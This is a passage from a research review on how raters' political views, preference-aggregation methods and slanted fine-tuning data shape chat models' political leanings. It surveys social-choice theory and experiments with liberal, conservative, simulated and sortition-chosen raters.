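If all raters answer honestly, the balanced answer wins 52% of judgments against the supportive one and 80% against the opposed one, an average of 66%. The supportive answer averages 64%. But if the largest group always picks the opposed answer over the balanced one, the balanced answer's average drops to 42% and the supportive answer ranks first.

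None of this shows that raters actually misreport their preferences. Contractors whose employer checks their work have a reason to be honest, while organised voters on a public site may not. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) looks at rules that remove the incentive to lie. Its main example is "random dictatorship", which picks one rater by chance and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, but a single person determines the outcome.

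Majorities can also be inconsistent, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain as the pool of raters grows, if preferences can take any form. Political preferences may be more orderly. If everyone favours the answers closest to their own position on a single left–right line, cycles cannot occur.

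### How much average usefulness can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured how much people can lose when a training method ignores how strongly they prefer one answer to another. They assume that each answer has a value between 0 and 1 for each person. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average value any model could achieve to the average value of the model the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get half the average value that was possible.

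Their results depend on how reliably people choose the answer they value more. Let s stand for this reliability (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it is unrelated to the penalty in training). With s = 5, someone who values A at 1 and B at 0 picks A 99.3% of the time. Someone who values B at 0.1 and A at 0 picks B 62% of the time.

Now suppose a fifth of the raters are of the first kind and four-fifths are of the second. A and B each win almost exactly half the judgments, yet A's average value is 0.2, two and a half times B's 0.08. If there are many answers like B, a method that uses only the judgments can do no better than guess which one is A.

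From cases like this, Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

which is about 2.5 for s = 5. One method reaches this limit: Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat on average. RLHF and DPO do worse. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, their worst case is at least about s when s is large, and at most the square of the limit, or 6.4 for s = 5. When they have to stay close to the starting model, it can grow exponentially with s.

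The exponential case needs an unusual setup, in which raters mostly compare A and B with a third answer that the chat model can almost never give. All these figures describe worst cases, and researchers disagree about how much they matter in practice. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists a later paper subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

Low distortion is also a different goal from political balance. In the pool where 65% of judgments favour A, Nash learning would move the model as far towards A as the rules allow, because no mix containing B can beat A.

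### What the remedies give up

Researchers have proposed several ways to treat raters in the minority better. This table compares them for the rater pool that is 70% liberal. "Satisfied" is the chance that a random member of the group prefers the model's answer to the other one.

| Rule | Model gives A | Liberals satisfied | Conservatives satisfied | Whole pool satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, β = 0.1 | 99.8% | 80% | 30% | 65% |
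| Match the share of judgments | 65% | 59% | 44% | 54.5% |
| Help the worst-off group most (max-min) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Train separately for each group | A to liberals, B to conservatives | 80% | 70% | 77% |

To preserve the distribution of raters' judgments, Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the model's probabilities match the shares the reward model predicts. Their first version made a small model write gibberish. A second version applied the new term only to text that the starting model found reasonably likely. It brought Llama 2 7B's probabilities about 29% closer to the reward model's on their measure, but made its text somewhat less fluent.

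Slocum and colleagues split the usual penalty in two, so that developers can set variety separately from closeness to the starting model. Full proportionality lowered the quality of the answers, and a compromise worked best. One reason may be that following the majority filters out mistakes. Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with its crowdworkers' choices, and if much of that disagreement came from careless crowdworkers, a model that reproduces their choices proportionally will give bad answers more often. Proportionality also means that two people who ask the same question may get opposite answers by chance.

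Other methods keep the disagreement inside the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, where a wide range is a sign of hidden context. They tested it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness judgments combined. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range cut the share of cases in which the model gave a harmful answer the higher score from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Applied to politics, this scoring would penalise any answer that some raters strongly dislike, which could encourage either balance or evasion.

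In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models so that, for each pair of answers, the share of models scoring an answer higher matches the share of raters who preferred it. They then train a chat model for each reward model. The method doesn't require knowing who the raters are, but it can't identify the real groups among them, because many different combinations of groups would produce the same splits. Finding a perfect match is computationally intractable in general, though a small set of models can come close. The developer must then run several chat models and decide whether to show users all the answers, let them choose a model, or pick one at random.

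**Max-min objectives** train a model to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists one such method, MaxMin-RLHF, among approaches to diverse preferences. In the example, conservatives gain 20 points compared with standard training and liberals lose 30. The sizes of the groups no longer matter, so a group with 2% of the raters can count as much as one with 60%, which makes the choice of groups a political decision.

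**Separate rewards for groups.** Giving each group its own answers satisfies the most people, if the groups are known. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends this idea to overlapping groups, such as women and conservatives. Its method gives every group the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole, and a better one if the group's members mostly agree. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

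The developer has to name the groups in advance and know who belongs to each, both during training and when people use the model. This is harmless when the subject is coffee. A chatbot that inferred its users' politics and gave them the answers they prefer would please more people, but it would also tell liberals and conservatives different things about the minimum wage.

If nobody recorded which group each rater belonged to, two-way choices may not contain enough information to separate the groups' preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes proposals to collect three-way or otherwise richer judgments instead, which would require more work from each rater.

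### Whether ratings express preferences at all

All these methods assume that raters have preferences to combine. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters often have none, especially on questions about values. It draws on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions on subjects they had never thought about, or gave different answers when the wording of the question changed.

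Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same PRISM participant had rated. Of 683 such pairs, 136, or 20%, had scores at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. In 44 of these 136, the text was identical. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as showing no real preference and 14 as showing preferences made up on the spot.

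In a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, and the less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the others. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ideology and other personal traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not fix it by recruiting raters from one political side.

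This evidence concerns scores, but most preference training uses choices between two answers. A rater who scores an answer 87 the first time and 54 the second might still prefer it to the alternative both times. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that many judgments of plain quality are probably stable, and that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

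Random answers would weaken a political lean in the data, but training could largely restore it. If 30% of the judgments in the mostly liberal pool were coin flips, the share for A would fall from 65% to 60.5%, and with β = 0.1 the model would still give A 98.6% of the time. Unlike random answers, reactions to wording can all push in the same direction. If raters slightly prefer "undocumented" to "illegal" because it sounds more polite, training can amplify that preference just as it would a settled opinion about immigration.

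## Experiments that change who the raters are

The most direct way to test whether raters' politics matter is to have liberals and conservatives judge the same answers. If they choose alike, or if models trained separately on each group's judgments behave alike, recruiting different raters would change little. Researchers have run parts of this experiment, but mostly on topics adjacent to politics, such as offensive language and tone.

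### Political attitudes and judgments of toxicity

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 American workers on Mechanical Turk to each rate how offensive and how racist the same 15 social media posts were. Five posts contained swearing, five were in African American English, and five expressed prejudice against Black people. The workers, 59% of them liberal and 29% conservative, then answered questions about their beliefs.

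Workers who were more conservative tended to rate the prejudiced posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.44) and the swearing as more offensive (0.17). Political leaning accounts for about 19% of the variation between workers in the racism ratings. Workers' answers to a set of questions about racial attitudes predicted those ratings better (−0.57).

In a second experiment, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. This time, political leaning did not significantly predict ratings of the prejudiced posts, although racial attitudes still did. Conservatives rated the posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. A more conservative group of raters would therefore be more lenient about some kinds of text and stricter about others.

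Developers use such ratings to train automatic filters, and Sap and colleagues noted that the creators of some toxicity datasets had deliberately chosen liberal workers. In a pilot study, they also examined Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. On the prejudiced posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of workers who scored high on the racial-attitudes questions, and at 0.17 with those of workers who scored low. The difference was borderline significant. Because they trained no models of their own, they could not say whether the detector's raters had caused the pattern.

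### Models trained on liberal or conservative ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers on five-point scales for toxicity, stereotyping, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with about three people rating each answer.

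All the prompts concerned gender, and some were hostile, such as one asking why women are so annoying. A small open model without safety training wrote the answers. The researchers told it to write some of them as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, so the raters saw answers that reflected quite different values.

Conservatives had about 27% higher odds than liberals of giving an answer a better rating for emotional awareness, which the researchers defined as correctly identifying and considering the user's emotions. So if a liberal had a 50% chance of agreeing that an answer was emotionally aware, a conservative would have a 56% chance. The paper's abstract gives the figure for emotional awareness as 27.9%, but the main text and appendix give that figure for sensitivity. Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly in their toxicity ratings, but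 men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train two versions of each of seven open models, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters. One version was trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness and the other on conservatives', with equal numbers of ratings from each group. Only 208 of the participants were conservative, compared with 587 liberals, so each group can have supplied at most about 1,040 ratings.

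GPT-4o-mini judged whether the trained models' answers were emotionally aware. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on average than those trained on conservatives' ratings (p = 0.010), or about five more emotionally aware answers per hundred. Training on everyone's ratings raised the score by 0.083 over the untrained models. The liberal and conservative versions did not differ significantly in toxicity (p = 0.500).

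Conservatives rated answers more generously than liberals did, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower. This may be because conservatives approved of answers that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, did not rate as emotionally aware, so their ratings trained the models towards a different standard. The judge's ratings may also have been closer to the liberals' standard. Two human experts checked 50 of its judgments and agreed with 85% of them.

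Another possibility is that the conservatives' ratings were less consistent. Ali and colleagues measured agreement within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For toxicity, alpha was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. Both figures are low, so neither group had a shared standard. If the conservatives also agreed less about emotional awareness, a model would learn less from their ratings, whatever their values were.

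The experiment is good evidence that changing the raters can change a model's tone. It did not measure political positions, and a model can be equally considerate of the user's feelings whether it argues for or against abortion rights.

### Majority votes and minority ratings

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement, which occurred on about 85% of the answers. They trained models on the toxicity ratings of all participants, combined in five ways, and measured the change in toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1:

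| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority vote for each answer | −0.158 |
| One rating per answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues concluded that disagreement contains useful information. The amount of data may also have contributed, because keeping every rating leaves about three times as many ratings as majority voting, which leaves one per answer. But averaging also leaves one value per answer, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating.

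Majority voting probably did badly because there were so few raters for five possible scores. When three people gave three different scores, the researchers chose one of the scores at random, which would explain why majority voting and picking one person's rating had similar results. Majority voting might lose less information with ten raters per answer, or with only two choices.

These results cover how toxic the models' answers were overall, not whether conservatives or liberals were happier with them, so they do not show that keeping every rating protects a political minority. A model trained on every individual choice can still side heavily with the majority, as the theory of preference training predicts.

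### A panel that matches the population

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried to make the raters resemble the American public rather than comparing political groups. They drew their raters from PRISM's participants using sortition, the method behind citizens' assemblies, which selects people at random but requires the final group to match the population.

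The researchers set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. An algorithm then designed a lottery over all the panels that met these quotas, so that the people least likely to be chosen had the best possible chance. The largest panel that could meet every quota had 145 people.

They trained several versions of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. One version used only the panel's ratings. Another used everyone's ratings, weighted by each person's chance of selection, so that people from groups that are scarce in PRISM counted for more. For comparison, they trained on all the ratings without weights, and on a sample that PRISM's creators had marked as representative of the United States.

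To test the models, the researchers used 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each principle, and then ranked the models' answers to all 3,000 questions by how well they followed the principles. It ranked each set of answers five times, in a different order each time. A model got 4 points for coming first and none for coming last:

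| Ratings used for training | Raters | Pairs of answers | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel chosen by sortition | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Everyone, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None (base model) | – | – | 1.49 |

The panel's model beat the model trained on everyone's unweighted ratings in 61.8% of comparisons. The version trained on weighted ratings beat the unweighted model in only 52.0% (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The order was the same for two smaller Llama models.

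The small gain from weighting suggests that representativeness was not the main cause of the panel's success. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted method has the same training objective as the average over all the panels the lottery could draw, so if representativeness were the main cause, weighting should have worked about as well as the panel did. They suggest that the lottery's better coverage of scarce groups helped, but the weights come from the same lottery.

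Repeated training on the same data is a plausible alternative explanation. All the models went through the same number of training steps, so the panel's model was trained on each of its pairs about 20 times, compared with 12 times for the US sample and twice for the full dataset. These three models ranked in order of how often their data was repeated. When the researchers shortened training so that the models' parameters had changed by similar amounts, the order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly, but the panel's model still went through its data about 12 times. Comparing it with a model trained on data from 145 people drawn at random without quotas would be useful. Drawing several panels would also help, since the published result depends on a single draw.

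The weighted version also adjusted for how many comparisons each rater had supplied, while the unweighted version gave more influence to raters who had supplied more. Some of the two-point gain may come from this adjustment rather than from the change in the mix of people.

The panel had no quota for politics, because PRISM's creators had not asked about it. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, and 27 were in Britain. The panel could match the American population on age and religion and still lean left or right. The test also did not show the models' positions on taxes or immigration, so the experiment is better evidence about selecting raters in general than about political balance.

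### Whether preferences pass through neutral conversations

Most requests to chatbots have nothing to do with politics. Raters' politics would matter much more if their choices between answers about holidays or cooking could also affect a model's political leaning.

A small exploratory experiment at Stanford University tested a version of this idea using nationality. The researchers took about 600 comparisons from PRISM participants in each of four countries: the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. They used only conversations in which participants could choose any subject. They trained a separate copy of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for each country, then compared the models' answers to international survey questions with the answers of people in each country.

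The models did not reliably match their own country's opinions better than those of the other countries. The American and British models were slightly closer to their own country's opinions, while the Chilean and Mexican models were slightly further from theirs, but all four differences were within the margin of error. The models also differed slightly in style. For example, the American model used more colons and the British one used more question marks. A classifier distinguishing those two models by style was right only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

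This is a weak test, because a tiny model trained on 600 comparisons might miss a subtle pattern. Nationality is also a poor stand-in for party, since each country's raters probably included people from the left and the right.

Training a model on a narrow, apolitical subject can change its political answers. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to prefer American sports teams from the coasts and another to prefer teams from the South. He expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both gave very different political answers from the original model, but their answers were usually similar to each other and showed no clear liberal or conservative direction.

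If a model's political answers change after training on liberal raters' choices, the change may have nothing to do with the raters' politics. Researchers also need to train a model on conservative raters' choices and check whether the two models' answers differ.

### Simulated Democrats and Republicans

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison and tested the models on political questions, but its raters were simulated. It used OpinionQA, which records how Democrats and Republicans answered survey questions.

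A model wrote eight answers to each of 500 questions on which the parties differed most, with each answer choosing one of the listed options. A simulated Democrat preferred the answer that chose the option most popular with real Democrats and rejected the one that chose the least popular. Simulated Republicans did the same with Republican opinion. The researchers then used DPO to train two copies of the model, one on the preferences of a group that was 90% Democratic and 10% Republican, and the other on those of a group with the reverse split. Both copies used the same questions and candidate answers.

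On 160 new questions, the two copies of Qwen 2.5 1.5B chose different answers 40.9% of the time, compared with 12.1% for Mistral 7B and 20.6% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B. In all five runs with each model, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback chose answers that were, on average, relatively more popular with Democrats. If the feedback had no political effect, a model's five runs would all lean that way by chance once in 32 attempts.

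The average political shift was small, though. The researchers measured it as the share of Democrats who had chosen an answer minus the share of Republicans who had. The values they used to calibrate a later simulation imply that the two copies' answers differed by about 2 to 5 percentage points on this measure. Some individual answers moved in the opposite direction from the feedback.

Two copies can also come to disagree by chance, and the main experiment had no pairs trained on the same political mix for comparison. A smaller test with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model offers a rough check. The copies disagreed on 31.9% of new questions when they learned from opposite groups, and on 3.8% when both learned from simulated raters drawn from the whole survey population. The researchers ran each version once, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the raters' politics caused most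 of the disagreement.

The shift sometimes spread to subjects missing from the training data. Törnberg and colleagues removed the questions on one subject, such as foreign policy, before training and then tested the models on that subject. Averaged over four subjects, the two Qwen copies still disagreed on 39.8% of the questions, and they differed politically in the expected direction in every run. The Mistral copies differed consistently in the expected direction only on economic policy and welfare. GPT-OSS's results varied with the subject and the wording of the prompt.

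The copies disagreed much less often when the researchers trained them with a lower learning rate and one pass through the data instead of two. The Qwen copies then disagreed on only 3.1% of new questions, and the Mistral copies on 3.8%.

The simulated raters were also far more partisan than real ones. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans prefer a higher minimum wage to the alternative. In a real group of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, 58.5% would choose the higher wage, compared with 46.5% if the proportions were reversed. Under the simulation's rule, every Democrat votes for the higher wage and every Republican votes against it, so the shares become 90% and 10%, a difference of 80 percentage points instead of 12.

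Real raters might still have a large effect, because preference training can exaggerate small majorities. With β = 0.1 and a starting model with no preference, full training would turn a 58.5% preference into about 97% and a 46.5% preference into about 20%. Real training often stops earlier.

A 90/10 split among a chatbot's users is also more extreme than current evidence suggests. Törnberg and colleagues cite their earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, who compared four AI systems and then chose one to help them answer questions. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. The gap between the parties was about 20 percentage points in the paid task. If two models were equally popular, a gap of that size would split each model's users roughly 60/40.

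The researchers worry that such differences could grow, as each model learns from its own users and then attracts more people like them. In their simulation of 5,000 users and four models, the differences grew when users cared enough about political fit and models adapted strongly enough to feedback. Pooling feedback from all users largely prevented this. The simulation shows the process is possible, but it assumes companies use feedback in a way they have not confirmed.

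### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains models on the choices of real liberals and conservatives and then compares the models' positions on policy. Researchers could run one with current technology, given careful recruitment and some controls that the existing experiments lack.

Researchers would recruit several hundred people from each political side, with similar ages and education, and ask them to judge the same pairs of answers. Pay, guidelines and working conditions should also be the same for both groups. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress may change a person's judgments. They have no data showing this, but keeping conditions equal would be easy.

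Some pairs should contain answers that take different positions on issues such as rent control or immigration. Others should contain answers to everyday requests, to test whether raters' politics can influence the model through neutral material. Training on a mixture of the two would also be useful, because a large effect from purely political data might disappear when political questions are as rare as they are in real post-training data.

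The researchers would then train several copies of the same model on each group's choices. They would also split a politically mixed group in half at random and train a model on each half. They could attribute a difference between the liberal and conservative models to politics only if it was larger than the difference between the two models from the mixed group. If one side judged less consistently, the researchers would also need to account for that, for example by comparing subsets of raters with similar levels of agreement.

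For the test, the models should answer new policy questions both in their own words and by choosing from a list. People from both parties should grade the written answers without knowing which model produced them. The scoring should have a separate category for balanced answers, because one group of raters might make a model more outspoken without moving it left or right.

Community Alignment could support a first attempt, because it records its raters' politics and includes many sets of answers that at least ten people judged, but relatively few of its raters placed themselves on the right, and many of its requests are about everyday subjects.

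A complete experiment would also have liberals and conservatives write example answers. Comparing only their choices between ready-made answers could miss the stage where contributors' politics have the most influence, given what Bhatia and colleagues found about supervised fine-tuning.

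## Experiments that change what the data say

Comparing models trained on data from liberals and conservatives would require recruiting hundreds of people, so changing the data directly is much cheaper. Several teams have trained copies of one chat model on text with different political content and compared the copies' answers. These experiments can show whether slanted data makes a model slanted, but not whether crowdworkers produce such data.

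### One-sided answers on a single topic

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, built IdeoINST, a dataset of about 6,000 instructions on six topics. Each instruction has a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. GPT-4 wrote the answers and most of the instructions, starting from survey questions in OpinionQA. On whether teachers should carry guns in class, for example, the left-leaning answer calls for gun control, and the right-leaning one supports arming teachers who pass a psychological evaluation.

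The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on roughly 1,000 answers from one side about one topic, after removing instructions that also touched on the other five. The models then wrote answers on all six topics, and GPT-4 labelled each answer left, neutral or right. A model's score is its share of right-leaning answers minus its share of left-leaning ones, so it runs from −1 to +1. These are the scores before and after training on answers about the economy alone:

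| Topic tested | Llama 2, before | After left data | After right data | GPT-3.5, before | After left data | After right data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | −0.66 | −1.00 | +0.88 | −0.78 | −1.00 | +0.94 |
| Crime and guns | −0.06 | −0.69 | +0.48 | −0.11 | −0.79 | +0.83 |
| Gender | −0.78 | −0.94 | +0.08 | −0.85 | −0.96 | +0.45 |
| Immigration | −0.02 | −0.80 | +0.20 | −0.29 | −0.84 | +0.78 |
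| Race | −0.83 | −0.96 | +0.39 | −0.82 | −0.97 | +0.70 |
| Science | 0.00 | −0.64 | +0.27 | −0.52 | −0.62 | +0.34 |

After training on right-leaning answers about the economy, both models leaned right on all six topics. The left-leaning data had a less visible effect on gender and race, where the models were already close to −1.

The lean did not always spread to other topics. When Llama 2 was trained on right-leaning answers about immigration, its score on immigration rose to +0.88, but it still leaned slightly left on the other five topics. On crime and guns it moved a little further left.

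Smaller amounts of data also shifted the model's scores. Training Llama 2 on 100 left-leaning answers about gender moved its score on immigration from near zero to about −0.7. Training it on 100 right-leaning answers moved its scores on the economy and race clearly to the right but hardly changed its score on immigration.

Chen and colleagues also mixed 1,000 one-sided answers about gender with Alpaca's 52,000 general examples, making about 2% of the data partisan. They report that training on this mixture still shifted the model substantially on other topics. But training on Alpaca alone also moved the model left, so part of the leftward shift from the left-leaning mixture came from Alpaca.

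The test encouraged partisan answers by asking for a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology", although the model could choose a neutral one. The scores therefore show which side a model takes when someone asks for a political stance. A user who asks whether immigration lowers wages might still get a balanced answer.

### Partisan posts and preference pairs

In *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024), people wrote some of the partisan data. The researchers took right-leaning posts from Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and left-leaning posts from political forums on Reddit. A large Llama model selected posts that expressed the intended ideology and, for each one, wrote an instruction that the post could plausibly answer. This produced 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples for instruction tuning.

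For DPO, the large model wrote both answers in each pair, producing 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning pairs. In one right-leaning pair about finding credible sources, the preferred answer recommends Fox News and Breitbart, while the rejected one recommends the New York Times and the BBC. Such contrasts were rare in the popular preference datasets that Bhatia and colleagues examined.

Agiza and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on these datasets. GPT-4 then rated the models' opinions of Trump, Bernie Sanders and the Republican Party, and their descriptions of their own ideology, from 0 (left) to 20 (right). After training on right-leaning data, Llama's answers scored close to 20. On the Political Compass Test, the models moved in the political direction of their training data, whether left or right. The researchers plotted these results but did not tabulate them, so the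 exact size of the shifts is unclear. Because the data covered politics in general, the experiment cannot show whether a lean spreads to new topics.

Training on raw posts, without instructions, moved the model's Political Compass score much less. Slanted text may therefore have more influence when it is presented as an assistant's answer, which is how crowdsourcing contributors write.

Both experiments show that a fairly small amount of consistently one-sided data can change a chat model's political answers. Ordinary crowdsourced data is rarely so consistent. Most of it is not about politics, contributors disagree, and some of their political answers are balanced. The experiments also put the partisan data at the end of training, whereas developers mix contributors' answers with other examples and usually continue with preference training.

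### Why a lean spreads to other topics

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked inside the models to find out why political stance spreads from one topic to others. They trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four Llama and Qwen models on one IdeoINST topic at a time. They compared the activity of individual neurons, the computing units in the network, as both versions processed the same text.

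For each topic, the researchers picked out the 5% of neurons whose activity differed most between the two versions. Nearly 90% of these were the same for all six topics. When the researchers copied the activity of these shared neurons from a right-leaning version into the original model, its answers moved right on every topic. Copying the activity of the topic-specific neurons mainly affected answers on that topic. So models seem to store much of their political leaning in neurons shared across topics, and training on the economy changes neurons that also affect answers about race.

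Zhang and colleagues then repeated the right-leaning training with the shared neurons frozen. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average shift on untrained topics fell from 0.63 to 0.42. The researchers call this a reduction of about 20%, which matches the absolute drop of 0.21 on their scale, but the shift shrank by about a third. Most of it remained, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

Even data without openly partisan opinions can have this effect. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with answers. They trained one version on free-market answers, another on left-leaning answers and a third on balanced ones. A Claude model wrote all the answers in dry academic prose and was not allowed to mention parties or politicians.

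A language model scored the trained versions' answers on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the free-market version moved 0.19 to the right and the left-leaning version 0.17 to the left. Answers to unrelated control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, the shifts were smaller, at 0.04 and 0.09.

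The balanced version also ended up to the right of the original GPT-4.1, possibly because balanced economics is further right than that model's usual answers. Whatever the reason, some of the free-market version's shift may have come from training on economics in general rather than from the free-market slant.

Another part of the change had no political direction. Training on free-market economics also made the model's far-left answers more extreme. Graham and colleagues gave the models prompts designed to draw out hard-left views and scored how extreme the answers were, from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.11, the left-leaning version 0.37 and the free-market version 0.31.

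Some of the datasets resembled ordinary professional advice. Training on 50 answers about human resources, which tended to explain workplace problems in terms of systems and structures, moved GPT-4.1 to the left by 0.15. A contributor could write such answers without thinking of them as political. But here too, every answer had the same slant, and the model was trained on nothing else. When the researchers mixed their economics data with an equal amount of general assistant data, the left-leaning version kept about half of its shift. The free-market version still differed significantly from the original model on only two of ten subjects.

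### From English to other languages

A political lean can also spread between languages. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) tested whether 15 chat models agreed with 239 political statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Six models answered consistently enough to analyse, and their positions differed little between languages, even though public opinion differs between the countries where people speak them. The models might have one set of positions for all five languages, or separate sets that happen to match.

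The researchers used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 on English data only. They took 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning statements from party manifestos and used each twice, with the answer options in a different order. The left-leaning version of each model was trained to agree with left-leaning statements and disagree with right-leaning ones, and the right-leaning version was trained to do the reverse. Each version learned to agree as often as to disagree, so a general tendency to agree cannot explain the results.

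The models' positions moved in the intended direction on most issues, and by similar amounts in all five languages. When Weeber and colleagues had the models write opinionated summaries, the versions trained to lean right were the least left-wing, but almost all the models still leaned left. The training taught the models only to agree or disagree, which may have limited its effect on longer texts.

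If contributors' data works the same way, answers written in English could affect what a chatbot tells users in Germany or Italy. This is less certain for languages such as Arabic or Chinese, which the experiment did not include. The experiment also did not test whether German or Italian data would affect English answers.

### Wikipedia and Grokipedia

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) measured which users' arguments a model accepts. Simulated users with five political orientations, from radical left to radical right, debated the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test with Qwen and Llama models. Users of every orientation argued both for and against each statement. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user might oppose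 it as state overreach.

Even when users defended the same position, the models were 13.6 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-wing user than from a right-wing one. To see whether training data could change this, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on political text from the same 52,304 articles in either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model. They repeated the experiment with the larger Qwen3-32B.

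| Model | Left-wing users' advantage after Wikipedia | After Grokipedia | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.1 points | −1.2 points | −14.4 points |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.6 points | +0.1 points | −8.5 points |

Training the smaller model on Grokipedia reversed the gap in raw acceptance rates, which then favoured right-wing and especially radical-right users. After adjusting for other differences between the debates, right-wing users' advantage over left-wing users was only 1.2 points, so the training mostly removed the original gap rather than creating an equally large one in the other direction.

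The comparison with Wikipedia is useful because both versions were trained on articles about the same subjects. The original Qwen3-8B and the Wikipedia version both favoured left-wing users, so further training alone does not remove the gap. But the two encyclopedias may differ in style as well as politics, and Wikipedia is not a politically neutral baseline. Encyclopedia articles are also more like the text that developers use to train base models than like contributors' example answers.

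### When neutral data moves the score

All these experiments are harder to interpret if training on any text can change a model's political answers. In Terry's experiment, models trained to like different sports teams often gave similar new political answers, which suggests that it can. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence of this in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*.

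They trained four small chat models on eight datasets, one political and one neutral for each of four tasks. The classification datasets were news articles and film reviews, and the question-answering datasets were political question-and-answer sessions and maths problems. The other two tasks were conversation and summarising. The researchers then ran the Political Compass Test nearly 2,700 times, varying the wording of the prompt and other settings.

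The neutral datasets significantly changed the score in 26 of 32 comparisons (four models, four tasks and the test's two scales), and the political datasets did so in 24 of 32. Some of the changes were large. On the economic scale, which runs from −10 to +10, Mistral's score moved 4.3 points after training on summaries of scientific papers and 2.4 points after training on summaries of political news. The researchers found similar problems with the 8 Values test, another questionnaire.

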